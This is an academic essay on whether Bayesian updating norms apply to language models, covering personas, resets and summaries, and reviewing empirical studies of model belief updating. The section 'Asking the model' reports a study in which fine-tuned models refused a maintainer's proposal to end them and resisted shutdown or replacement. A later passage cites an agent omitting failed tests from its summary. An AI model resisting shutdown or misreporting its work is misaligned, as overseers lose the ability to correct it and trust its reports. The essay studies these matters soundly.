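Beckmann and Butlin look for something more stable than a role the model plays temporarily. They define a persona as a lasting profile of dispositions that recurs across contexts and can be interpreted as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. They cite a study in which Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. In one of the models, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. In all three, the main dimension measured how close a character was to the default assistant.

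Beckmann and Butlin then ran a small experiment on a conversation in which a model had drifted into presenting itself as conscious. They moved the numbers stored for its earlier replies about 15% along this dimension but left the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original numbers and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. The result is preliminary and comes from a single model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through stored internal states.

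Based on these findings, Beckmann and Butlin propose two more candidates. On the instance-persona view, the believer is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active. That believer stops existing when the persona changes, even though the new persona can still draw on everything stored earlier in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider this a drawback, because the new mind would be connected to another mind's past from the start.

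On the model-persona view, the believer is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a given persona, in whatever conversation that persona appears. This believer survives resets, and Ana and Ben are both talking to it. It therefore believes both that the meeting is on Monday and that it isn't. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a very similar case and reply that such a mind would have many independent branches, and that contradictory beliefs in different branches are no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times.

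A person may have different credences at different times, as long as the evidence accounts for the difference. If branches are like times, as in that reply, each branch should conditionalize on its own evidence, which gives a credence of 0.9 in Ana's branch and 0.1 in Ben's. The thread view requires the same credences, so it and the model-persona view differ mainly over who the believer is.

The case for personas as believers would be stronger if different personas in one model had different beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite mixed evidence on this. One study found that a pattern encoding whether a claim is true depended on the active persona. Another found that playing historical figures left a model's representations of truth largely intact, while training on narrow harmful tasks changed them more broadly. If Ana asks an assistant to talk like a pirate, it probably keeps the same belief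 about the meeting. It is also uncertain whether personas have natural boundaries. The model-persona view needs them to identify the same persona in separate conversations.

### Asking the model

A model's own account of itself might seem to settle which part of the system is the believer. Beckmann and Butlin mention *The Artificial Self* (2026), in which Douglas and colleagues explore how models could conceive of their own identity and the consequences for safety. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested the effects of training a model to hold one such conception rather than another.

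Researchers chose five things that "I" could refer to: the weights, the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. For each, they generated 1,200 short dialogues stating what "I" refers to and when it persists or ends, and filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment. They then fine-tuned five openly available models on each set, which gave 25 variants. They presented each variant with hypothetical choices, generally collecting 64 responses per scenario.

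In one scenario, a maintainer proposed ending what the variant had learned to identify with. In another, the model had to decide whether a separate deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences was itself. In a third, the maintainer proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to either an identical or an unrelated deployment. The figures are averages over the five models.

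| "I" refers to | Rise in refusals to end it (percentage points) | Identical deployment "is me" | Accepts identical replacement | Accepts unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | 52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | 27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| No added training | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |

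The training did not make the models resist change in general. Refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons when the proposal was to end something that the variant did not identify with. Hao and Ho acknowledge that they trained each variant only once and used another language model to classify the responses. They also acknowledge that the choices were hypothetical, so the results concern stated preferences rather than actions.

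The experiment also shows why a model's self-description cannot identify the believer. With 1,200 training dialogues, Hao and Ho could produce a variant that usually accepted an identical deployment as itself or one that never did. Neither kind of training changed how information moves between deployments. A version of Ana's assistant that identified with its weights would still lack the information in Ben's message. The original models almost never accepted the identical deployment as themselves, but earlier training produced that answer too, so it is no more authoritative. A self-description may still affect behavior, for example by making an assistant more likely to rely on notes it classifies as its own.

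### Choosing a believer for a purpose

On Hedden's time-slice view, all norms are synchronic, meaning that they concern only a single time, so we don't have to decide whether a believer survives a reset. But the view doesn't settle how many believers there are at one time, a problem Hedden (2019) discusses in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*. It is irrational for one agent to believe both P and not-P, but two agents can disagree without irrationality, and it is sometimes unclear whether there is one agent or several.

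Hedden rejects several possible criteria and concludes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. He compares this to the view in metaphysics that any collection of things, however scattered, makes up a further object. Which agents deserve attention depends on our purposes in calling things rational or irrational. On this view, Ana's thread, Ben's thread and the whole office assistant service could all count as agents at once, though only the service would have contradictory beliefs.

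If the comparison holds without restriction, Ana and Ben together also make up an agent with contradictory beliefs about the meeting. Nobody would criticize that agent, so a contradiction matters only when there is a reason to care about the agent that has it. One reason to apply updating norms is to find out whether a believer has used its evidence well, which is a reason to apply them to believers whose evidence can affect their credences. That believer is usually the thread, but if an assistant keeps notes, it may be a character that lasts from one session to the next.

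An office manager who relies on the assistant to schedule everyone's meetings has a different purpose, so the contradiction in the whole service is what matters to her. She can complain to the company that sold it even if no single believer was irrational, because the service she bought as one assistant turned out to be two that don't share information.

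## Do language models update as the norms require within one conversation?

The assumption that there is one continuing believer is safest within a single conversation, as long as neither the model nor its persona changes. If the model mishandles new evidence, we can't excuse the error by saying that a different believer held the earlier credence. Researchers can therefore measure fairly directly how well models meet the updating norms.

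### Conditioning on text

In one sense, a language model conditionalizes automatically. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any longer passage. For any text t and any continuation s, it follows that

P(s, given t) = P(t followed by s) / P(t)

This has the same form as conditionalization, with t as the evidence. It holds whatever the weights are, because the multiplication defines the probability of the longer passage.

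But researchers estimate a model's credence in H from its answers to a question about H, and nothing guarantees that these answers obey Bayes' theorem. Take the coding agent again, where H is the claim that its program contains a bug. Its prior odds are the odds of "yes" against "no" straight after the question. Its posterior odds are the same odds when a report of a failed test comes before the question. According to Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds should equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the failed test is with the bug than without it. If we also take the likelihoods from the model, by checking how probable the report is after each answer, the theorem requires that

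P(report, question, yes) / P(report, question, no) = P(question, yes, report) / P(question, no, report)

Both sides contain the same pieces of text in a different order. A model may learn to give them equal ratios, but the way it computes probabilities does not guarantee this. For example, the agent might start with odds of 3 to 7 that there is a bug, treat a failed test as four times as likely if there is a bug as if there is not, and still give "yes" and "no" equal probability after reading the report. Its distribution over text would be coherent, but its credence in the bug would be 0.5 instead of 0.632.

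### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the problem is unavoidable. He claims that any system that works by predicting the next word is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it will accept even though together they guarantee a loss.

In his example, A and B are claims that cannot both be true, and the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely A and B are.

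| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose the model always writes its most probable answer. Asked how likely A is, it writes 30%, and for B it writes 40%. But for "A or B" it writes 30%, because P2 and P3 agree on that figure, which gives it a probability of 0.6. If the model bets according to these figures, it will pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true and $40 for a similar bet on B, and it will sell a similar bet on "A or B" for $30. It then loses the $40 difference whatever happens, because if A or B is true, it owes the $100 it wins to the buyer of the third bet, and if neither is true, none of the bets pays out.

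A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, where the first two add up to the third. Choosing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, doesn't make the model consistent, because it may then give different answers to the same question.

Goldstein's argument assumes that the model's token probabilities respect the meanings of the sentences, that the model is uncertain which percentage to write, and that each question comes in a fresh context. In a single conversation, the model has its earlier answers of 30% and 40% in view, and a capable model will then answer 70%. Goldstein accepts this, and distinguishes the agent of the model, which he thinks is bound to be incoherent, from the agent of the context, which need not be. Likewise, if the agent's prior and likelihoods are in the transcript, nothing prevents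 it from calculating that its new credence should be 0.632.

Coherence between a model's answers in one conversation depends partly on luck. Suppose a model that samples its answers has a 30% chance of first saying that A is 10% likely. If it says so, its later answers have to fit that one to be coherent. The model could then update flawlessly from a prior it picked at random. Goldstein compares this to "resolute" choosers, who stick to an earlier choice even when they now prefer something else.

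The assumption of uncertainty is doubtful even across separate contexts. If the question is about the model's own credence in A, the right answer is 21%, and a model could be nearly certain of writing that. Goldstein replies that training discourages such certainty, because the text a model learns to predict is varied and developers penalize extreme predictions. This reply is more convincing for pre-training than for later training that rewards correct answers. A model that writes out the average before answering has little uncertainty left about its answer. The guaranteed loss comes from the step that turns a distribution into a single answer. Developers can change that step without changing the model, for example by averaging the token probabilities directly, which gives 21%, 25% and 46%.

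### Responses to new evidence

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, tested models from five families that had only been pre-trained. The largest had about 15 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The researchers used GPT-4o to write rival hypotheses, pieces of evidence and conversation histories in 10 categories. For each pair of hypotheses and each piece of evidence, they compared how far the log odds between the hypotheses moved with how far they should have moved, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

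The correlation between the two, which Imran and colleagues call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, would be 1 for a perfect updater. Among the models they report in detail, it ranged from 0.477 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.743 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, based on 6,460 comparisons per model. It rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters.

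Every model updated less than it should have. For the largest Qwen model, the slope of actual against expected changes was 0.482, where a perfect updater would have a slope of 1. If the coding agent updated at that rate, a failed test would raise its credence in the bug from 0.3 to about 0.46 instead of 0.632. Imran and colleagues do not know why the models fall short, but the slope was flatter when the model considered the evidence less probable. Some of the shortfall may be an artifact, since random error in the measured likelihoods flattens the slope even for a perfect updater. The researchers calculated the priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate contexts, so no single instance revised its credences, and the results describe the rule by which the weights turn evidence into credences.

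Another way to measure updating is to ask the model how confident it is. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and school mathematics, with different kinds of evidence or none. They tested the assumptions that evidence for a hypothesis should raise confidence in it, evidence against it should lower confidence, and irrelevant evidence should make no difference. The table gives some of their results.

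| Evidence supplied | GPT-4o, science: confidence | Accuracy | GPT-3.5-turbo, mathematics: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% | 0.740 | 8% |
| Correct | 0.986 | 92% | 0.998 | 95% |
| Conflicting with the truth | 0.875 | 68% | 0.931 | 2% |
| Correct and conflicting | 0.977 | 91% | 0.949 | 78% |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 70% | 0.765 | 7% |

Correct evidence raised both models' confidence on all three subjects. Stronger evidence, such as a controlled experiment instead of a casual observation, also raised their stated confidence. The results fit the other two assumptions less well. GPT-4o became less confident when the evidence was irrelevant, and only GPT-4o showed a statistically significant drop when the evidence conflicted with the truth. In mathematics, GPT-3.5-turbo became much more confident after reading misleading evidence, even though its answers were almost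 always wrong.

This last result may not be a failure of updating, because the models reported their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and the evidence could change the answer. In one illustration, a passage says that animals use chloroplasts to convert food into energy, and the model switches its answer from mitochondria to chloroplasts, with a confidence of 0.8. Its credence in mitochondria has presumably fallen, as conditionalization would require of a believer who trusted the passage. To test the norm, researchers have to measure a model's confidence in the same hypothesis before and after it sees the evidence.

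### Changes of mind without new evidence

A model's credences can also change when it has received no new information about the question. Falck and colleagues (2024) found that, on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, models violated the martingale property, which requires expected future credence to equal present credence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for violations on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question repeatedly, adding each answer to the context before the next.

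A model's own answers are not new evidence about the question, so the average probability of each option should stay the same from one answer to the next. The researchers could compute these probabilities exactly because there were only a few options. In their main example, Llama's averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The way models condition on text allows this drift, because it makes the second answer's probabilities depend on the first answer but doesn't require the two answers to have the same probabilities overall.

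Kim, Lee and colleagues found that they could reduce the drift either by starting the list with answers the model had given when asked in the ordinary way, or by fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. But stable credences can be inaccurate. On a test of common sense, Llama's settled credences favored the right option 50% of the time without starter answers and 78% with five, the same as its score when asked once in the ordinary way. The martingale property is necessary for correct updating but not sufficient, since a coding agent that ignored every test result and kept its credence at 0.3 would also satisfy it.

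### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure for models that reason in writing. A second model, GPT-4o, reads the reasoning as it develops and rates the belief it expresses from 0 to 1. If b is one rating and Δb is the change to the next, the researchers fit the line

Δb = M × b + c + error

to a large number of cases. The slope M is the Martingale Score. The usual fitting method sets it to the covariance of b and Δb, divided by the variance of b.

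If the martingale property holds, the average change in credence is zero for every starting credence, such as 0.2 or 0.8. The earlier credence then doesn't help predict the change, so the covariance between them is zero, and so is M.

A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones. If M is 0.1 and credences of 0.5 stay put on average, a credence of 0.8 will on average become 0.83 and a credence of 0.2 will become 0.17. He et al. call this entrenchment, because the model moves further toward the answer it already favored. With a slope of −0.1, 0.8 would become 0.77 and 0.2 would become 0.23, which is a sign of over-reaction, meaning that the earlier credence has too little influence on the later one. A slope of zero doesn't prove that the model updates well, because if every credence rose by 0.1, the constant c would absorb the change and M would still be zero.

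He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for each reasoning step, so the effect can build up over a long chain. Telling models to think critically made little difference, with an average score of 0.072 against 0.075 with no instruction.

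The evidence for entrenchment was weaker when two copies of a model debated each other. In the forecasting debates, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

A forecaster can satisfy the norm and still score badly, because the martingale property concerns how a believer expects her own credence to change, while the score averages how credences did change over many questions. The two match only if the believer's expectations are accurate. Suppose a perfectly coherent forecaster is too cautious at first, giving 0.6 to a group of claims of which 90% are true and 0.4 to a group of which 10% are true. Good evidence will tend to raise her credences in the first group and lower them in the second, so she will look entrenched. An overconfident forecaster who conditionalizes correctly will look as if she over-reacts.

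He and colleagues do have evidence that the models were not merely cautious at first. In forecasting, predictions tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero. Setups with a score near zero did slightly better than always answering 0.5, while those with a score of 0.04 did worse. They did not find this relationship for the papers.

### How noise imitates over-reaction

GPT-4o's ratings are imperfect. He and colleagues compared them with those of two people on small samples and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. Rating errors bias the Martingale Score in a particular direction, as well as making it noisier.

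Suppose a model's credence is 0.6 throughout, but its first rating is wrong and its second is correct. A first rating of 0.7 will make the credence seem to have started high and fallen, and one of 0.5 will make it seem to have started low and risen, so both errors look like over-reaction.

More generally, let the first rating be the true credence p₁ plus a random error e₁, and the second be p₂ plus e₂. The measured change is then

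Δb = (p₂ − p₁) + e₂ − e₁

The error e₁ raises the first rating and lowers the measured change by the same amount, which creates a negative covariance between them. For a believer whose true slope is zero, the measured slope in a large sample will be

M = −(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true credences + variance of the errors)

If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the true credences and 0.1 for the errors, the slope is −0.01 / 0.05, or −0.2, so a perfectly rational believer would appear to over-react badly. This noise can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and it probably made them too small. But it is a serious problem for a study that finds negative scores.

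Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, identified the problem and proposed a correction that uses a third, earlier rating. If b₀, b₁ and b₂ are ratings at successive steps, the corrected slope is

covariance of (b₂ − b₁) and b₀ / covariance of b₁ and b₀

The error in b₀ does not affect b₁ or b₂, so it cancels out on average. The researchers checked the correction on 300 simulated experiments. In each, they took the exactly known credences of an ideal Bayesian reasoner and added noise similar to that in their real measurements. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicts. The corrected slope was 0.002, within the margin of error of zero.

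### Agents that receive data

Akke and colleagues applied the corrected measure to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model searched for the best candidate in a set of possible proteins, molecules or reaction conditions. At each of 10 steps, it proposed a batch of experiments and then saw the results, which came from published data. A second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option, such as a particular temperature, was to be part of the best candidate. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with a separate measure based on the experiments the first model chose, so its stated beliefs were closely related to its choices.

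After the correction, the slopes were still negative at every step, whether the prompt gave the full chemical details, hid the names or disguised the task entirely. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models over-react to new data. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later steps.

They confirmed this with a second measure, which compares how much a credence moves with how much its uncertainty falls. For a single claim with credence p, the uncertainty can be measured as p × (1 − p). For any believer who satisfies the martingale property, the average squared change in credence equals the average fall in uncertainty. In the bug example, the test lowers the uncertainty from 0.21 to about 0.143 on average, so both quantities are about 0.067. The models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, even after a correction for noise, which inflates this measure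 too.

The correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the judge misreads a model's phrasing for a step or two before the error fades, some negative bias will remain. A model that conditionalizes correctly could also show a negative slope if its prior was too confident about the chemistry, because its response to the first batch of data would look like a large over-reaction. Akke and colleagues' simulated reasoner avoided this problem because the simulation drew the true answer from the reasoner's own prior. Their results show that the models' earlier beliefs were too extreme in light of later ones, but the prior may be at fault as well as the updating.

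These findings may be compatible with He and colleagues' opposite result. Their models mostly reasoned over information they already had, while the biochemical agents kept receiving data. A model might become more committed to an opinion as it reasons alone, yet abandon it too quickly when new results arrive. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the arrival of data may not fully explain the difference. The lack of a common direction matters for developers because an instruction to give new evidence more weight might help a model like those Imran and colleagues tested, but would probably make the biochemical agents worse.

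### Meeting a norm and being bound by it

These experiments measure how well models meet the norms, which doesn't settle whether the norms apply to them. Poor results are no evidence that the norms don't apply. If the coding agent has credences and the failed test is evidence, then moving its credence from 0.3 to 0.46 is a mistake, even if every model makes it.

Updating as the norms require would not show that the norms apply to a model either. Akke and colleagues' simulated reasoner conditionalizes perfectly, but it is a short program that nobody would call rational. The models that Imran and colleagues tested were trained only to predict text, so on Hofweber and colleagues' account they generally have no beliefs. If so, their updates can come closer to Bayes' theorem as the models get larger, even though the norm does not apply to them.

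Extreme incoherence could still mean that a model has no beliefs for the norms to govern, and Goldstein thinks exploitability may have this effect. The failures observed within a conversation look too mild for that. Evidence for a claim usually raises the model's confidence in it, and in the biochemical tasks the agents' choices matched the beliefs researchers attributed to them fairly well.

Models that update badly within a conversation could do better, so they are not exempt from the norms on grounds of inability. Goldstein's argument leaves room for coherence within a single context, and fine-tuning reduced the drift that Kim, Lee and colleagues observed. A model that could not comply might be exempt, since it is odd to require the impossible.

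## What should a system believe after its context is erased?

A coding agent that reads about a failed test and ignores it makes an avoidable mistake, but after a reset, an agent may ignore the same test only because nothing in its context mentions it. Suppose the failed test raised the agent's credence that its program has a bug from 0.3 to 0.632, and someone then clears the conversation. If the thread is the believer, the next agent to start work is a new believer with no earlier credence to maintain. If a summary replaces the conversation instead, the thread continues, and the same believer now has less evidence. In both cases the agent needs some credence about the bug, and conditionalization doesn't determine what it should be.

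### Lost evidence

Conditionalization is a rule for learning, and it never lowers a credence of 1. One way to apply it to forgetting is to let it cover any stretch of time, so that a person's final credences should equal her initial credences conditional on whatever she learned in between. Hedden objects that someone who is certain she had cereal this morning would then have to stay certain for the rest of her life. She will eventually forget the meal without learning anything that counts against her having eaten cereal.

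We could instead take the rule to apply only when new evidence arrives. It then doesn't cover forgetting, and Hedden replies that it can't be a complete account of rational changes of belief. So once every trace of the test is gone, the rule either requires the coding agent to have a credence of 0.632 or requires nothing.

### Two Roads to Shangri-La

A case that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius published in 2003 shows what a better rule would have to do. Two paths lead to Shangri-La, one by the mountains and one by the sea. The guardians toss a fair coin to decide which path a traveler takes, heads for the mountains and tails for the sea. If she goes by the mountains, she sees them and remembers them afterward. If she goes by the sea, she sees the ocean, but at the gate a false memory of the mountains replaces her memory of the journey. She knows these rules before she sets out.

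Suppose the coin lands heads. The traveler's credence that she is going by the mountains is 0.5 before the toss and 1 once she sees them. Inside the city she has a vivid memory of mountains, but she would have had one whichever path she took. Her credence should therefore be

P(mountains | memory) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Conditionalization can't produce this drop from 1 to 0.5, because she learns nothing at the gate that bears on her route. She hasn't forgotten anything either. Her memory is genuine, but she can no longer rule out that it is false.

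Someone who counts knowledge as evidence might object that she still remembers the mountains and so still knows which way she came. Hedden answers that she loses this knowledge at the gate, because if the coin had landed the other way, she would have held the same belief and been wrong.

Schwarz shows in *Shangri La Variations* that the best plan for the traveler depends on when she makes it. Suppose she can choose in advance what she will believe inside the city, but the choice can't depend on what she believed on the road. If she chooses while walking through the mountains, she should choose to remain certain that she came that way. This plan would have misled her if she had gone by the sea, but she knows she didn't. If she has to choose before the coin toss, she should choose a credence of 0.5 in the mountain route. Her squared error will then be 0.25 either way, whereas certainty about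 the mountains would give an error of 0 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5.

Schwarz also replaces the traveler with a robot that loses its record of the route at the gate. The most accurate design would make it certain of the path it actually took, but the robot's designers don't know how the coin will land. Schwarz thinks we should judge whether a design is rational using a prior with no information about the particular case, which again gives 0.5. He suggests that a rational agent would lose its knowledge of the route, although an ideal one would keep it.

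An agent about to lose its context is like the traveler in the mountains. It has just seen a test pass, so from its perspective the best message to its successor is "be certain that the test passed". A developer deciding how far agents should trust such messages is like the traveler before the coin toss, and has to allow for agents that misread the result. The successor should be as cautious as the developer, because it can't tell whether the agent that wrote the message was right.

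### An agent that resumes from a summary

A summary is usually more informative than a memory in Shangri-La. Suppose an agent runs a test that it thinks has a 0.5 chance of passing, and a summary then replaces the output. The summary records every pass correctly, but it also records 10% of failures as passes. When the agent resumes and reads "passed", its credence that the test passed should be

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 0.91

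If the test passed, the agent was certain of it just before the summary replaced the output. Its credence in a pass should now fall to 0.91, although the summary is correct and there is no new evidence against a pass. If the summary reads "failed", the agent should be certain that the test failed, since this summary never records a pass as a failure.

How confident the agent should be that the test passed depends on how often the summary lists failed tests as passed, and on how likely a pass was before the agent ran the test.

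| Failures recorded as passes | Credence after "passed", from 0.5 | Credence after "passed", from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The bottom row is the Shangri-La case, where the record is the same whatever happened. For a single result, an agent that doesn't know the error rate can use its expected error rate. If it thinks 0% and 20% are equally likely, for example, it can use 10%, and the answer is still 0.91. The uncertainty matters more when one summary reports many results, because a careless summary is likely to contain several errors.

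### Hedden's replacement

Hedden proposes a rule that gives these answers without mentioning earlier credences. Let P be the uniquely rational prior, and let E be all the evidence a believer has at a given time. Her credence in H at that time should be

P(H | E)

He calls this rule Synchronic Conditionalization. It agrees with the traditional rule as long as evidence only accumulates. A believer who has E1 and then learns E2 moves from P(H | E1) to P(H | E1 and E2), the same result as conditionalizing on E2. When evidence disappears, it drops out of E. If 0.3 is the rational starting point for the coding agent, its credence should return from 0.632 to 0.3 after a reset that leaves no trace of the test, whether or not it is still the same agent.

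The rule depends on a thesis called Uniqueness, that for any body of total evidence there is exactly one rational state of belief. Hedden shows why he needs it with the example of Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics from breakfast to afternoon tea without new evidence. Physicists at a conference may hold the same range of views and all be rational, which seems to suggest that one person's beliefs must be consistent over time in a way that different people's beliefs need not be. Hedden thinks the physicists may rationally differ only because their evidence differs. Frank's evidence stays the same, so at most one of his views can be rational.

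Permissivists hold that more than one response to the same evidence can be rational. They might allow the coding agent to start with a credence of either 0.3 or 0.5, and so to reach either 0.632 or 0.8 after the failed test. A permissivist who accepted only synchronic norms would have no objection to an agent that alternated between 0.632 and 0.8. Conditionalization rules this out by requiring a believer to update from the prior she started with.

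Hedden gives two arguments for Uniqueness. The first is that a permissivist has to regard her own opinions as arbitrary, because she could have started with different ones and been equally rational. The second is that what we ought to believe depends on what the evidence supports, and that can't be two different things at once.

The main objection is Gideon Rosen's observation that jurors can disagree about a hard case, and paleontologists about what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone being unreasonable. Hedden replies that a juror can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable in the everyday sense. The jurors also have different memories and background knowledge, so they don't share all their evidence. And once they learn that they disagree, they should probably move their views closer together.

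Language models make the appeal to background knowledge harder to assess. Two models from different companies can receive the same text and give different credences. Their evidence differs if their training counts as evidence, but if only the context counts, their evidence is the same, and Uniqueness implies that at least one of them is at fault. Nobody could say which, because nobody knows how to write down the uniquely rational prior. Hedden accepts that formal rules alone won't pick it out, and appeals to further standards such as simplicity and explanatory power.

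These standards can conflict. Where there is no privileged way to weigh them, Hedden recommends an imprecise credence that covers every acceptable weighting. If both 0.3 and 0.5 were acceptable starting points, the agent should keep both, update them to 0.632 and 0.8 after a failed test, and return to 0.3 and 0.5 when a reset erases the result.

Hedden also describes a version of his view without Uniqueness, on which it is irrational at any time to be disposed to replace one's present credences with others. A person who forgets something or has a change of heart doesn't necessarily break this rule. He concedes that the rule may permit dramatic swings in credence, since people don't always act on their dispositions.

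### Titelbaum's rule for forgetting

Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, repairs the diachronic norm instead of replacing it. His rule, Generalized Conditionalization, compares a believer's credences at any two times. Let G stand for everything she has become certain of in between, and L for everything she was certain of but no longer is. Then, as long as the conditional credences exist,

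P_later(H | L) = P_earlier(H | G)

Ordinary conditionalization covers an agent who has lost no certainties. Smith (2013) gives an example of forgetting in a review of Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties*. He rolls a die one evening, sees a six, and a year later doesn't remember the result. His credence that he rolled a six was 1/6 before the roll and 1 after it. A year later, he has the same relevant certainties as before the roll, so his credence should be 1/6 again.

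The rule requires the coding agent to return to whatever credence it started with, whether 0.3 or 0.5, so the rule doesn't need Uniqueness. It also links the credences before and after the reset. Supposing that the test failed, the fresh instance should give the bug a credence of 0.632, as its predecessor did. The instance can comply without remembering anything, so being unable to recover the test doesn't excuse breaking this norm.

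Smith objects that people usually forget gradually. The moment someone stops being completely certain of the six, the rule seems to require their credence in it to drop from 1 to 1/6, when it would be natural to become only slightly less confident. One reply is that they are still certain of something relevant, such as that they seem to remember a six. But that certainty can fade too, and they would then need to be certain of something else relevant. Titelbaum accepts that his framework may not suit every situation. The problem is less serious for a reset, which removes text all at once, than for a very long context, in which a model may recall early passages less and less reliably.

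### Unchanged weights

There is a simple argument that language models need neither Uniqueness nor a diachronic norm. A reset doesn't change the weights, so every new instance starts with the same prior, and instances that receive the same evidence end with the same credence. A model with fixed weights can't switch to a different prior for no reason, the way a person may wake up with a different outlook.

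Unchanged weights guarantee the same response only to the same text, and the same evidence can be worded differently. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, and so can adding an irrelevant passage, as Kim, Kim and Thorne found with GPT-4o. A fresh instance that reads the test result next to an unrelated note may therefore respond as if it had a different prior.

Sampling causes a similar problem. If a model's starting credence is partly random, it can change with each reset even though the weights stay the same, so the model behaves like Fickle Frank.

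Unchanged weights also only explain why instances agree, and don't show that disagreement would be wrong. Suppose a company has two models with reasonable starting credences of 0.3 and 0.5, and assigns one at random after each reset. After reading about the failed test, the agent has a credence of 0.632 or 0.8, depending on the model. Every instance is rational by a permissivist's synchronic standards, yet the agent as a whole seems worse than one that always used the same model.

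In *Continuing on* (2015), Titelbaum suggests that changing beliefs without new evidence is a problem because it undermines reasoning, which takes time. If an agent approves three parts of a program using one prior, and a successor with another prior builds on those verdicts, the final conclusion may not fit either prior. This is a reason for steadiness during a long task, but a much weaker one for steadiness between unrelated conversations.

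The argument from unchanged weights does support a weaker version of Hedden's rule, on which an instance's credences should equal the model's own prior conditional on all the evidence the instance now has. This rule is synchronic because the prior is part of the model's present dispositions. A model that followed it would be consistent across resets, but it might be consistently wrong. If it always starts with a credence of 0.3 that a program contains a bug, when 60% of such programs do, being consistent doesn't make it any better.

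### Carr's case for norms across time

In *Don't Stop Believing*, Jennifer Carr argues that a theory with only synchronic norms can't explain what is wrong with discarding evidence. She describes a man with strong views on whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against them and ought to become less confident. Instead he involuntarily loses all trace of the study and remains just as confident. His beliefs may fit the evidence he has at each moment, so the fault seems to lie in the change from one moment to the next.

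Hedden considers a similar case and replies that the fault is the man's bias. While the man is biased, he is irrational for being so, even if his belief fits his remaining evidence. If he later loses the bias, nothing about him may be irrational. Hedden compares him to someone whose bias keeps him away from the conferences and bookstores where he would have met the evidence. As long as that person doesn't suspect this, his belief may be rational, and Hedden sees no reason to treat lost evidence differently from evidence a person never had.

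The reply works well for an agent that leaves failed tests out of its summary. The agent has the failures in its context as it writes, so we can criticize it for omitting them. Its successor sees only the successes and may reason well from them. If the successor knows that such summaries tend to omit failures, it should treat a test's absence from the summary as evidence that the test failed.

In another of Carr's cases, a random process rather than a bias replaces nearly all of an agent's beliefs every minute. Asked where she is from, she says Orlando, a minute later Paris, and a minute after that Guelph. At every instant her beliefs are coherent and satisfy all the other synchronic norms. Carr thinks the agent is plainly doing worse than someone with stable beliefs, and that this is enough to show that there are diachronic norms, whether or not we call her irrational. Hedden discusses a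 very similar case, in which a demon keeps changing a person's experiences and erasing her memory of the changes. He says her shifting beliefs are bizarre and unfortunate but not irrational. He adds that failing to be omniscient also leaves people worse off without making them irrational.

Carr argues that we should judge rationality by the standard of an ideal information gatherer, who isn't omniscient but doesn't throw away what she has learned. She reports Schwarz's argument that if we were building a robot to gather information for us, we would program it to change its beliefs only in response to new evidence. This is a good reason to build agents that way, but it is less clearly a reason to criticize an agent after someone else has erased its evidence.

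Carr also denies that inability is an excuse. Someone with paranoid delusions may be unable to stop believing contradictions, but that doesn't make him rational. She compares the norms to traffic laws, which tell drivers not to get speeding tickets, to pay any tickets they do get, and to go to court if they don't pay. Similarly, believers should be coherent both at a time and over time, but if they can't manage both, they should at least be coherent at a time.

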